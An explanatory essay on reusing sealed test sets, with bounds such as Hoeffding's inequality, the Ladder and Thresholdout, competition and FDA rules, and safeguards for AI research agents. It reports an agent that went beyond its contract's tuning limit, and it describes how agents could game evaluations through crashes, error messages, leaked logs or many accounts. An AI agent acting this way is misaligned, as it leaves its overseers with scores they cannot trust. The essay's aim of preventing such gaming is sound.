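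With only 36 quarters, the evidence for any of the runs is weak. The one-sided p-value for Run 2 is 0.127, so a method no better than the simple average would do at least this well about one time in eight. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, Run 3's holdout figure changed from 1.089 to 0.962, while the figures for Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed.

The last two columns show why exclusions belong in a registration. Excluding the four quarters of 2020 changes subset average B from slightly better than the simple average to slightly worse. Both choices are defensible, and Shin reports both results. A researcher who reported only one could have picked it after seeing the results.

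The agent's contract limited it to tuning one method and included the sentence "Do not try to combine with other methods." But the contract also listed "combining previous near-misses" and more radical approaches as options if the agent ran out of ideas. According to the log, all three runs eventually departed from the original question by going beyond tuning. Run 2 ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting the combined forecast for its most recent error. Without that correction, its holdout figure would have been 0.990 instead of 0.811. Software can check which file an agent edited, but it can't easily check whether the new code still answers the researcher's question.

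The log also shows why the crash rule needs care. It recorded crashed experiments as having an error of zero, the score of a perfect forecast. Shin excluded these entries from all comparisons, but a program that selected the lowest error in the log would have picked a crash as the winner.

The contract fixes the search, but like the papers in the alignment study, it sets no threshold for success on the final test. The protocol also cannot guarantee that the holdout was new to the agent. The agent had no file with the later data, but its language model may have learned during training how the euro area economy developed after 2016, so Shin describes the holdout as a guardrail rather than proof.

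### A bug found after unsealing

The hardest case for a registration is a bug that the team finds after seeing the sealed score. If the team ignores the bug, it publishes a number it knows to be wrong. But people look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, and a repair gives the method another chance to pass. Suppose a useless method has a 2.5% chance of passing the test. If the team looks for bugs only after failures, and each repair amounts to an independent second try, the chance rises to 4.9%. A second try on the same sealed items isn't independent, so the increase would be smaller, but the first score may also influence choices made during the repair.

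Lin had to correct a result of this kind, although the test questions were not sealed. An early analysis of three sets of 200 questions had shown a gain of 4.7 points from combining better frames with a transcript of the video's speech. But the software had not inserted any transcripts on two of the three sets. When the transcripts were added after the question, accuracy fell by 10 points on one of these sets and 13 on the other. Placing them before the question removed the harm on the first set but not on the second.

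Lin published the correction and labelled as post hoc the later finding that transcripts help on the third set when they come first. The label is right because the first results had prompted the new analysis. Repairing the transcripts had raised the question of where to put them, and each such question adds another choice.

What a team should do depends on where the bug is.

| Location of the bug | What to do | Status of the new score |
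|---|---|---|
| The computing system, which stopped the run before anyone saw a score | Repeat the run with the same code and seed, within the registered number of retries | The registered result |
| The evaluator, for example labels in the wrong order | Repair it, then rescore the same frozen method and the baseline | A correction, published beside the original score |
| The frozen method | Keep the registered score, freeze the repaired method and test it on fresh sealed data | A result for a new method |

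A repaired evaluator can still give a fair test, because the method hasn't changed since before the unsealing. The repair should have only one reasonable form, such as putting the labels back in order. If several repairs are reasonable, someone who hasn't seen the scores should choose one, and the team should register that choice before rerunning the evaluator.

A bug in the method is different, because the team froze the bug along with the rest of the method. The registered score is a correct measure of how the faulty program performs. Even an obvious repair creates a new method, and the decision to make it may have depended on the sealed score. If no fresh data exist, the team can run the repaired version on the old set, but it should report the score as exploratory and count the run as another use of that set, since repeated use makes the set less reliable as a test.

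A rehearsal would catch many of these bugs. Before unsealing the test set, the team runs the entire final procedure on the selection set, including the baseline, the crash rule and the statistical test. It also checks that each part of the method worked as intended. Counting the questions that received a transcript would have revealed Lin's bug at once, and Lin's software now reports this number. Lin also found that the software had skipped a tool for detecting scene changes because it had never been installed. The software gave no warning then, but it does now.

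The team can also divide the sealed set and keep one half closed in case the first test goes wrong. This reduces the test's statistical power. With half the items, the smallest gain it can reliably detect grows by a factor of √2, for example from 2 points to 2.8.

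## How many times a result may be tested on the sealed set

Keeping half of a sealed set in reserve makes sense only if a team can't use the first half twice. Under the strict rule, which Powell and colleagues recommend for brain research, each sealed set gives one confirmatory result and any further result needs a new set. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021), on machine learning in production software, allows the final test to run more than once if the developers learn nothing about the outcome.

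The rule assumes that nobody used information from the sealed items to choose the method, and that the stated margin of error allows for every score somebody looks at. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a case where both assumptions fail. A researcher scores one model on the test set, and the next day tunes another that seems to have a much lower error rate. Testing both models gives two chances of a misleading score. The first score may also have influenced the second model, since the researcher might not have tuned another if the first had scored higher.

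Testing several models on the sealed set requires only a small statistical correction if the researcher listed them all beforehand, but a large one if any model depends on an earlier score. Neither problem affects the first result, so a team that reuses a sealed set doesn't have to withdraw what it has already published.

The rule is often stricter than it needs to be. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, 2026) found that even tuning directly on the test set often had only a small effect on two standard datasets. But a team that follows the rule doesn't have to estimate how much damage breaking it would do.

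### What counts as a use

A computation on the sealed set counts as a use if its result can influence a later choice, even if the run did not finish or nobody reports it.

| Event | Does it count as a use? |
|---|---|
| The run crashes without a score, and the team restarts the same frozen method | No. Only the restarted run counts |
| The run crashes after printing a partial score | Yes, if a person or agent can read the printout |
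| The team scores the same frozen baseline again on the same items | No, if the score comes out the same, because nobody learns anything new |
| After seeing the scores, the team retunes the baseline or trains it with new seeds | Yes |
| Another team, which knows no earlier score, tests its own method | Yes. It adds one method to the list |
| A parallel agent reads the score and goes on searching | Yes. Its later methods depend on the score |
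| A new project builds on a published sealed score | Yes, if the project uses the same set for its own test |

A partial score can be quite informative. Suppose a run crashes after 500 of 5,000 items with 76% correct, and the team had hoped for 80%. The standard error on 500 items is about 1.8 points, so the full run will probably score below 80%. Restarting the same frozen method still counts as a single use, because nobody made a choice between the crash and the restart. But if the team changes the method first, even just to fix the crash, it does so after seeing a result from the sealed data. The evaluator can avoid this problem by writing its progress to a file that nobody can open until the run is complete.

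A crash can leak a little information even without a score. If the method fails on an unusually long input, the team learns that the sealed set contains such inputs. A team could also write a program to crash whenever the test data have some property, so that the error message reveals whether they have it.

Competition organisers differ on whether failed runs count towards the submission limit. SIGNATE, a Japanese competition platform, counts a submission even if it ends in an error, according to its help page *If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission*. In a challenge on the research platform Synapse, each team had five scored submissions in total and invalid ones didn't count, according to the organisers' replies in the thread *what is the maximum number of submission per day*. Counting failed runs limits what entrants can learn from errors, but it also means a team can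 lose a submission to a formatting mistake.

Even if every team follows the one-use rule, the best score on a shared set can be misleading. If 50 teams test one method each on the same 5,000 items, and none of them knows another's score, every score is an unbiased estimate. But if a reader picks the method with the highest score, that score is likely to be too high because it was selected from 50. If all the methods have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 1.3 percentage points too high on average. The count of uses therefore has to include every team's tests.

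### The cost of a fixed list

The cost of testing several methods is easy to calculate if the team fixes the list before anyone sees a score. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average strays far from its true value. For one method scored right or wrong on n independently drawn items,

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With k methods, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, or 2k·e^(−2nε²). Statisticians call this step the union bound. It holds however similar the methods are. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

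ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of the true accuracies. For 5,000 items and a risk δ of 5%, the margin ε is 1.9 percentage points for one method, 2.4 for ten and 2.9 for a hundred. The margin for a hundred methods is only about one and a half times the margin for one, because it grows with the logarithm of k rather than with k itself.

The margin covers all the scores at once, so the team may look at every score and then pick the best method. The winner's score still tends to be too high, but the error stays within the margin except in the tolerated 5% of cases.

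Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative margins of error because it holds for any accuracy and any number of items. For methods that are right about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.1 percentage points for one method, 1.6 for ten and 2.0 for a hundred.

A research agent can use this by submitting all its finalists together. Scoring ten frozen methods in one batch reduces precision by half a point compared with scoring a single method. If the agent submits them one at a time and reads each score, the formula no longer applies.

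In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) describe a way to turn a step-by-step search into a fixed list of hypotheses. The scientist pretends that each hypothesis has failed on the sealed data, moves on to the next, and tests the whole collection at the end. They consider this impractical because hypotheses can take a lot of resources to produce and people can't reliably simulate how they would react to a failure. A research agent doesn't have to simulate its reaction, because the software can return "not confirmed" after every submission, save the method, and score all the saved methods when the search is over. The agent may still use unnecessary resources by searching long after it has found a method that would have passed.

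### Why the formula fails once a score gets out

Hoeffding's inequality requires the tested method to be independent of the sealed items. If an earlier score on those items influences the choice of a later method, the later method is not independent of them.

Combining random guesses shows how badly the formula can fail. Suppose the sealed set has 5,000 yes-or-no items, and a program submits 100 sets of random guesses. It could have listed these in advance, so the formula holds, and all 100 scores lie within 2.9 points of 50% with 95% probability. The program then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of the 100 sets on each item. The vote scores about 54.5% on the sealed set, although it would still be right only 50% of the time on new items. The formula still gives a margin of 2.9 points for 101 methods, but the vote's score is about 4.5 points too high because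 the vote depended on the earlier scores.

Ordinary searches do far less damage, and other bounds do cover adaptive searches, at a higher price.

### Cutting the set into slices

A team that expects to revise its method after a sealed result can split the set beforehand and open one slice at a time. The team can use every earlier score to revise the method, because those scores came from items outside the new slice. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each slice, and the union bound can again combine the risks.

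The drawback is that each method is tested on fewer items. The table gives the margins for a sealed set of 5,000 items, with a total risk of 5%.

| Number of methods | Fixed list, each method scored on all 5,000 items | One slice per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points (5,000 items) |
| 2 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points (2,500 items) |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 5.1 points (1,000 items) |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 7.7 points (500 items) |
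| 100 | 2.9 points | 28.8 points (50 items) |

Slicing the sealed set into k equal parts multiplies the margin of error by √k, so two or three slices can be worth having, but a hundred are useless. Nakkiran and Błasiok show more generally that the number of tests a set can support grows exponentially with its number of items if the list of methods is fixed in advance, but only linearly if each test needs new data. By the formula, 5,000 items could check about 1.8 billion fixed methods to within 5 points, but only four if each method needed its own equal slice.

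The slices don't have to be equal. A team might use 500 items for each of two interim tests and keep 4,000 for the final one. The margins would be 6.9 points for the interim tests and 2.4 for the final test. This suits a project that needs only a rough warning from the interim tests, provided the team sets the sizes before opening the first slice.

When a new method and an old one are scored on different slices, chance differences between the slices affect the comparison. It is better to score the old method again on the new slice. This is fair to both methods because the old one was frozen before anyone opened that slice. Each slice then tests two methods, and the calculation has to count both.

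A company that updates its model every day would need a lot of new data. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how many labelled items a test set needs to meet a strict standard, a margin of 1 point with 99.99% confidence. Using a one-sided form of the inequality, they found that one model needs about 46,000 items and 32 models fixed in advance need about 63,000. The 32 models need about 156,000 if the developer learns after each test whether the model passed, and about 2 million if each model has a separate test set. At their estimate of two seconds per label, one person would need about 140 working days to label the 2 million items, compared with four or five days for the 63,000.

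### Limits in competitions

Competitions have had to limit use of the sealed set through rules that thousands of people can follow. On Kaggle, each competitor chooses finished submissions for the final evaluation, usually two, according to a guide from the publisher Packt. These are in effect a fixed list of methods, and the better of their scores on the private test set decides the competitor's rank.

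Taking the best of several private scores introduces selection bias, which grows with the number of entries. With 1,000 test items, a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the better of two equally good submissions scores 0.7 percentage points too high on average, and the best of 100 scores 3.2 points too high. DrivenData, another platform, ran a competition that ranked competitors by their best private score across all submissions, without letting them choose final ones. This rule favours people who submit often, even if they see no private score until the end. Their advantage is probably smaller than the figures above suggest, because one person's submissions tend to resemble each other.

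The organisers of CryCeleb2023, a contest to tell infants apart by their cries, noticed this problem before their deadline. They had planned to reveal the private scores early and let participants choose their best solution, but they dropped the plan in an *ANNOUNCEMENT* because it would have favoured participants with many diverse entries. Instead, they kept the private scores hidden and let each participant nominate up to five systems. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of five would score 1.5 points too high, so the change limits the advantage but does not remove it.

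Some organisers allow several submissions but give no feedback on them. In Yang's *Dear organizers*, a Synapse thread started by an entrant, the organisers said they would allow a limited number of submissions, so that entrants could correct errors, and wouldn't report any accuracy until the deadline. An entrant can then repair a broken file but can't use one result to improve the next submission. If only the last valid submission counts, the extra attempts also add no selection bias.

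*ARC Prize 2025* reported scores on its private tasks only once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their solutions before receiving their scores. This lets outsiders check that a team didn't change its method after seeing its score.

Submission limits are hard to enforce when they apply to each account. In a medical imaging challenge on whole-body scans, each participant could submit two models for the final test. The organisers acknowledged in the forum thread *How many submissions are allowed in both the categories* (2024) that they couldn't prevent a team of n people from making 2n submissions, and asked teams to coordinate. The problem is much worse when a developer can start a hundred agents, each with its own account, so for research agents the limit should apply to the organisation that runs them.

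### A developer's first encounter

When Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, launched its leaderboards for language models, it announced that by default a model would be eligible only the first time its developer had any model tested on the prompts (Scale AI, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). As with ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, testing a commercial model means sending the prompts to its developer, which could keep them in its logs.

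A limit per model would offer little protection, since a developer could learn the prompts from one model's test and train the next model on them. The limit per developer also prevents a developer from using one model's score to tune the next for the same prompts. It doesn't prevent a developer from learning from other developers' published scores.

This approach requires a steady supply of new prompts. If a developer released four models in a year and Scale AI never changed the prompts, only the first model would qualify. The company said it aimed to refresh the leaderboards several times a year. It also reserved the right to make exceptions, for example for a major launch where it considered the risk of overfitting low. It would show such a model greyed out, with a note about the risk. The label is useful, but the exception depends on the company's own judgement, and readers are likely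 to be most interested in the models that receive it.

### Test data for medical devices

New test data are especially hard to get in medicine, where each case may need a patient's scan and a confirmed diagnosis. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. It discourages the repeated use of test data but sets conditions for companies that want to do it.

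If a company changed only how its software marks an image between tests and didn't retrain the algorithm, it may be enough to recruit new doctors who don't know the earlier results. If it retrained the algorithm or built a new one, the agency encourages a test on newly acquired cases.

For companies that reuse cases anyway, the agency recommends drawing each test set at random from a larger database that grows over time, and setting a small fixed limit on how often any case may be used. It doesn't specify the limit. Suppose a company draws 1,000 cases for each test from a database of 10,000. Even if the database doesn't grow, the second test will contain only about 100 cases from the first, and the third about 190 from the first two, so an algorithm tuned to old cases would gain little from them.

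The agency also recommends a "firewall" between the people who run the test and everyone else, especially the developers, with only summary results passing through. This keeps developers from studying individual cases, but they can still use a summary score to guide the next version, so the company also needs the limit on reuse.

If a test set contains old cases, the company should report separate results for the cases it has used before and those it hasn't. A better score on the old cases would suggest that the software has become tuned to them. The FDA acknowledges that the smaller groups give less precise results. With 500 cases in each group and an accuracy of about 80%, the comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so a smaller difference would not show that the reuse was harmless.

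### Keeping the record

Someone outside the team whose method is being tested has to count the uses, because the team may forget an abandoned run or decide that it didn't matter. The FDA recommends an access log that records who used the data, under what conditions and with what summary result. The audit trail should also show how much the company has used the same cases to test other algorithms, including tests whose results it never reported. In its companion guidance on describing such devices, the FDA asks for a history of how the company built and used its training and test databases.

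For research agents, the evaluator can keep most of this record automatically. Each entry should give the time, the hash of the method, the registration it belongs to, the result, and everyone who received the result. The evaluator should create the entry before scoring, so that a crash can't erase the evidence that the sealed set was used. Like any other sealed result, the log has to stay closed to agents and developers during a search.

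Renggli and colleagues built this kind of counter into a system for continuous integration, the practice of testing software automatically after every change. One team supplies the test data and states in advance how many models it will test, for example 32. Another team develops the models. The system calculates how many items the test needs, counts each evaluation and raises an alarm when it reaches the stated number of models. If the calculation assumes a fixed list of models, the system accepts every new model and emails the result to an address the developers can't read.

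The separation is only nominal if the same people belong to both teams, which Renggli and colleagues note can happen in practice. A small research group could ask a colleague from another project to hold the data and the log. The colleague needs the authority to refuse another run but doesn't need expertise in the method.

### Retiring a sealed set

A sealed set should be retired once it has been used as many times as its margin of error allowed for. It should be retired earlier if someone who works on the methods has seen the items or the results for individual items, because these can reveal far more than a score. It must also be retired if the data no longer represent the cases that matter. For example, the FDA recommends retiring images from outdated equipment, even if they haven't been overused.

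Public benchmarks can become unreliable even if few results are tested on them. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, in August 2024. OpenAI's later post *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the set as increasingly contaminated and recommended another benchmark. The tasks were public rather than sealed, so limiting the number of tests wouldn't have kept them out of training data.

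A set that has reached its limit is still useful for search. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets for a series of challenges and demoting the old one to a validation set after each round. Renggli and colleagues' system also lets the test team release an exhausted set to the developers. In the example of the 150 equally good methods, the winner's score on 1,000 items was 3.3 points too high. If a new search added a retired set of 5,000 items to those 1,000, the excess would fall to about 1.4 points.

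Demotion has to wait until every team due to be tested on the set has finished. The old and new sets must also be properly separate. If scans of the same patient appear in both, giving developers the old set would reveal something about the new one. Outdated or wrongly labelled data shouldn't become search data, since they would guide the search toward the wrong methods.

Once developers have the old set, no later score on it is a sealed result, however long ago the last test was. Powell and colleagues mention that if new data are unobtainable, as they may be for a rare disease, researchers could instead use the lockbox several times and correct the statistics for the number of uses.

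## Ways to reuse a sealed set during an adaptive search

A team can correct its statistics for repeated use of a test set even when each result influences the next method. The correction must be larger if the agent learns more about the set. An agent that learns almost nothing about the items can't tailor its methods to them, so an evaluator can answer many submissions if each answer reveals very little.

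Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) started the general theory in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They studied how many adaptively chosen questions an evaluator can answer accurately from a set of n items, where each answer is an average, such as a model's accuracy. If the evaluator returns exact averages, the number grows only in proportion to n, as it would with fresh items for every question. Adding random noise to the answers raises it to roughly n². Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method with a practical running time can go much beyond n² for arbitrary questions. The methods below can handle far more submissions than that because they give only partial answers.

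### Counting the methods an agent could have tested

For a list of k methods fixed in advance, the margin of error is √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)), where δ is the tolerated risk. An adaptive search has no such list, but we can count the methods it could have led to.

1. Hold everything fixed except the test items, including the training data, the instructions and the random numbers that the agent draws. The agent's first method is then settled, and each later method depends only on the answers so far.
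2. If every answer is pass or fail, there is one possible first method, two possible second methods, four possible third methods, and so on. Together they form a tree.
3. The tree doesn't depend on which test items somebody happens to draw. Each method in it is therefore independent of the items, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one separately.
4. The real search follows one path through the tree. If all M methods in the tree have measured accuracies within ε of their true accuracies, so do the methods on that path. The union bound over the tree gives the old formula with M in place of k:

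ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)).

Nobody has to write out the tree, because only its size matters. The result is called a description-length bound because log₂ M bits are enough to state which of the M methods the agent reached. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version that covers any kind of analysis. If an analysis goes wrong with probability at most β for each fixed set of earlier answers, and there are M possible sets of answers, then it goes wrong in an adaptive search with probability at most Mβ.

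Suppose an agent runs five adaptive tests on 5,000 items and learns only whether each method passed. Across all possible sequences of results, it could have tested at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different methods. With a risk of 5%, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. If the agent writes a sixth method after the fifth answer and the team also wants to know its accuracy, there are 32 more possible methods and the margin rises to 2.8 points.

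| Tests on 5,000 items | Possible methods | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from a fixed list | 5 | 2.3 points |
| 5 adaptive, pass or fail | 31 | 2.7 points |
| 5 adaptive, each on its own slice of 1,000 | 5 | 5.1 points |
| 50 from a fixed list | 50 | 2.8 points |
| 50 adaptive, pass or fail | about 10¹⁵ | 6.2 points |
| 50 adaptive, each on its own slice of 100 | 50 | 19.5 points |
| 50 adaptive, full accuracy scores | about 10¹⁸¹ | 20.5 points |

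Reporting full scores removes the advantage of reusing the set. The tree then has 5,001 branches at every step, and the guarantee for fifty tests is slightly worse than if the set were cut into fifty slices. With pass-or-fail answers, 5,000 items support 30 adaptive tests to within 5 points, compared with four tests on separate slices.

The same count works for the information that leaves a search. Bertran and colleagues let one agent search with full scores, then compress its strategy into a message of, for example, 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent builds the final model from this message and the training data. The model can depend on the test items only through the message, so M is the number of possible messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test items, the margin is nearly 20 points, because the count includes every meaningless string of tokens. Giving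 more weight to sensible messages would tighten the margin, but how to choose the weights is an open question. The guarantee covers only the second agent's model, not the one the first agent found.

### The Generic Holdout

Fifty pass-or-fail answers allow 10¹⁵ possible methods only because any pattern of passes and failures could occur. If the search must end at the first pass, the agent can continue only after a failure, so the tree of possible searches has a single path. A search with s tests then has at most s possible methods, the same number as a fixed list of s methods.

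In Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout, the scientist or agent explores one part of the data freely and submits each hypothesis, together with a test for it, to an evaluator that holds the other part. The evaluator returns only true or false. The search ends after k confirmations or s tests. If each test has a probability of at most p of confirming a false hypothesis, the probability of confirming any in the whole search is at most sᵏp.

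For example, an agent may submit up to 1,000 methods to find one with a true accuracy above 80%. With 5,000 items and a total risk of 5%, the evaluator should confirm a method only if it scores at least 83.1%. If the search may continue until it has three confirmed methods, the required score rises to about 84.9%. The drawback is that a method with a true accuracy of 82% will usually fail, even though it exceeds 80%, and the agent won't learn how close it came.

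If the search is to continue, the evaluator must not reveal by how much a method passed. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend a second holdout for teams that want to publish a p-value for the confirmed hypothesis. They present their method as an alternative to preregistration, because the scientist can form hypotheses along the way and must fix only the rule for judging them in advance. For a research agent, the team would also need to register s and k.

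SparseValidate, an earlier method by Dwork and colleagues, suits the opposite case, where nearly every check succeeds. It limits the number of failures instead of the number of passes. The same mathematics applies because it requires only that one of the two answers be rare.

### The Ladder

Competitors want a leaderboard to show scores, not just true or false. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to display scores while revealing little about the test set. It works with losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of items a method gets wrong. The organiser chooses a step size η, and the evaluator handles each submission as follows.

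1. Compute the submission's loss on the test set.
2. If the loss is more than η below the best loss on display, round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it.
3. Otherwise, display the old best loss again.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the display shows an error rate of 20%. A submission with a 19.4% error rate leaves the display at 20%, while one with 18.6% lowers it to 19%. A competitor who sees 20% again can't tell whether the submission nearly succeeded or was far worse.

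The proof again counts paths through a tree. Anyone who knows which submissions changed the display, and what it then showed, can reconstruct every answer. Each change lowers the displayed loss by at least η, and a loss can't fall below zero, so the display can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions arrive. A larger η leaves fewer paths but makes the display coarser. With the best choice of η, the guaranteed error is proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. With full scores, combining random guesses can produce a √(k/n) error, which grows much faster with k.

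The guarantee is still too weak for most comparisons between methods. With 5,000 items and a step of 7 points, which is close to the best choice, the count in the proof gives a maximum error of about 18.5 points for 50 submissions and 20.5 for 1,000. Twenty times as many submissions add only two points, but an error of around 20 points would hide most real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the best loss so far, not the loss of every submission, and this restriction lets the Ladder avoid the n² limit.

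For practical use, Blum and Hardt recommend a version without a fixed step. The evaluator compares the new submission item by item with the current best and displays a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. If two methods differ in correctness on 10% of 5,000 items, the required improvement is about 0.45 percentage points, and it is smaller for methods that agree more often. In a single comparison, chance alone would produce an improvement above this threshold about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the rule heuristic because the submissions depend on earlier answers and the evaluator repeats the test many times. Their theorem covers only the version with a fixed step.

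They tested the practical version against an attacker who combines random guesses, using a leaderboard of 4,000 items with random labels. When the leaderboard reported scores to five decimal places, the combined guess seemed far better than chance. The Ladder's error was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest of the random guesses. Each new best score makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker gets useful answers less and less often. This is good evidence that the Ladder resists one well-known attack, but other attacks might do better.

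### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues simplify the Ladder further. Their evaluator keeps the best loss private and returns to the agent only whether each submission improved on it. Before the search, the team sets a maximum number of submissions, T, and of improvements, K. The search ends when it reaches either limit.

The margin for this one-bit ladder follows from the same counting argument. With the training data and the agent's random numbers held fixed, the positions of the first j improvements determine which method made the j-th improvement, because every other answer was "not improved". The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The other j − 1 improvements can occur at any of the remaining T − 1 submissions. The number of methods that could have made the j-th improvement is therefore at most

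Nⱼ = (T − 1 choose j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of T − 1. For the third improvement in a search of 50 submissions, this is 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these methods. If the team divides the total risk δ equally among the K improvements, the margin for the j-th one is

εⱼ = √(ln(2KNⱼ/δ) / (2n)).

The table gives the margins for 5,000 items, at most 50 submissions and 7 improvements, and a total risk of 5%.

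| Improvement | Possible methods | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

All seven margins hold at once, so they can show that the search made real progress. If the first method scores 70% and the seventh 80%, the first method's interval ends at 72.4% and the seventh's begins at 75.3%. The intervals don't overlap, so the seventh method is also better on new data, apart from the 5% risk. The evaluator can reveal these scores once the search is over.

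Since Hoeffding's inequality is too cautious for methods with high accuracy, Bertran and colleagues replace it with a bound based on relative entropy,

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how poorly a true accuracy of q fits a measured accuracy of p. The interval contains every q for which n × KL(p‖q) is at most ln(2KNⱼ/δ). At a measured accuracy of 94%, the seventh interval runs from 2.5 points below the score to 2.0 points above it, instead of 4.7 points either way. At 80%, the intervals are about a fifth narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality.

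Larger searches need more data. For 700 submissions with 20 improvements, Hoeffding's margin for the last improvement is 9.6 points on 5,000 items and 3.0 points on 50,000. An agent can waste an improvement by getting just one more item right. The evaluator could require a minimum gain without invalidating the margins, because the proof depends only on the number of possible answers, not on the rule that produces them.

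### Thresholdout

The ladders never give the agent a method's accuracy during the search. Thresholdout, the main method in the 2015 paper on holdout reuse by Dwork and colleagues, needs five inputs and returns a number for every submission.

- The training set gives a first estimate of each method's accuracy, which the agent could compute for itself.
- The holdout is the protected data.
- The threshold T is the difference between the two accuracies that the evaluator will tolerate, for example 4 points.
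- The noise rate σ sets the size of the random numbers that the evaluator adds.
- The budget B limits how often the evaluator may correct the first estimate.

Before the first submission, the evaluator adds a random number to the threshold. It draws this number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and makes large values rare. It then follows these steps for each submission.

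1. If the budget is zero, return no answer.
2. Compute the method's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add another random number to the noisy threshold, for this submission only.
4. If the two accuracies differ by no more than the result, return the training accuracy.
5. Otherwise, return the holdout accuracy plus a random number. Reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

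(The paper's introduction describes the last answer as a noisy training accuracy, but the algorithm and the proof use the holdout accuracy.)

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the noise is small. If a method has 83% accuracy on the training set and 82% on the holdout, the agent receives the answer 83% and learns only that the two accuracies are close. If a method has 90% on the training set and 81% on the holdout, the agent receives an answer near 81%, which uses one unit of the budget.

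The noise is there to provide differential privacy. A procedure has this property if replacing any single item in the data hardly changes the probability of any answer. An agent that sees only such answers can learn about the source of the data but very little about particular items, and anything it derives from the answers has the same protection. Dwork and colleagues prove that a method chosen using only these answers will probably have similar accuracy on the holdout and on new data.

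With suitable settings, the guarantee is that every answer is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance τ of the true accuracy until B methods have had training accuracies that were wrong by more than τ/2. The required number of holdout items grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a very large number of submissions is possible. It grows faster with B, roughly as the square root of B when B is large.

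The constants in the proof make the guarantee unusable at ordinary holdout sizes. For 50 submissions, a budget of ten, a tolerance of 5 points and a risk of 5%, the theorem's formulas require about 51 million holdout items. Fifty separate slices would give the same accuracy with 76,000 items in total. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

Their simulation used much looser settings. It had 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then predicted each label by a vote of up to 500 of them. With an ordinary holdout, this classifier seemed to be right more than 63% of the time because hundreds of slight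 chance correlations had added up, as with combined random guesses.

With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%, apart from the 4 points the threshold allowed. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real relationship with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations show that the idea can work in a simple case, but they don't test the guarantee, because the noise was smaller than the proof requires and came from a different distribution.

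Thresholdout works poorly for a research agent if the first estimate comes from the training set. Large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so most submissions would trigger a correction and quickly use up the budget. But Dwork and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any other source of first estimates. The search score is a natural choice because the evaluator would then use its budget only when the agent had overfitted the search set. A one-sided version saves more of the budget by ignoring cases where a method does better on the holdout than expected.

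### Premises that agents can break

All these guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and the agent. Hoeffding's inequality requires items drawn independently from the source that the claim is about. If 5,000 scans come from 500 patients, and a method is either right on all ten scans of a patient or wrong on all ten, there are effectively only 500 items, and the margin for the seventh improvement grows from 4.7 points to 14.9. The team can avoid this error by counting patients instead of scans. The metric also has to be an average of bounded scores, such as accuracy. Bertran and colleagues therefore calculate intervals only for their five classification tasks, not for those that measure an unbounded loss.

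The count of possible methods is valid only if the counted answers are the agent's sole source of information about the test items. Agents have many other sources, including error messages, old logs and a developer who sees the private scores and rewrites the prompt. Some of these can be included in the count. For example, if the evaluator can return "error" as well as pass or fail, each answer has three possible values, and the margin for 50 adaptive tests rises from 6.2 to 7.6 points. Counting doesn't help if the agent can read a file of labels.

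When agents share their results, their submissions need to be counted together, because each agent's next method may depend on answers the others received. Nine agents with 50 submissions each make 450 submissions. If all nine use a single one-bit ladder that allows seven improvements in total, the last margin is 6.0 points, compared with 4.7 for one agent. Separate ladders would allow more improvements in total but would need a larger margin.

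The team also has to set the limits on submissions and improvements before the search. If developers extend a search because it is still improving, or afterward state the smallest limits that fit what happened, the limits depend on the test items and the union bound no longer holds. Software can enforce the limits, and generous ones widen the margin only slightly. Allowing 100 submissions instead of 50 raises the last margin from 4.7 to 5.1 points.

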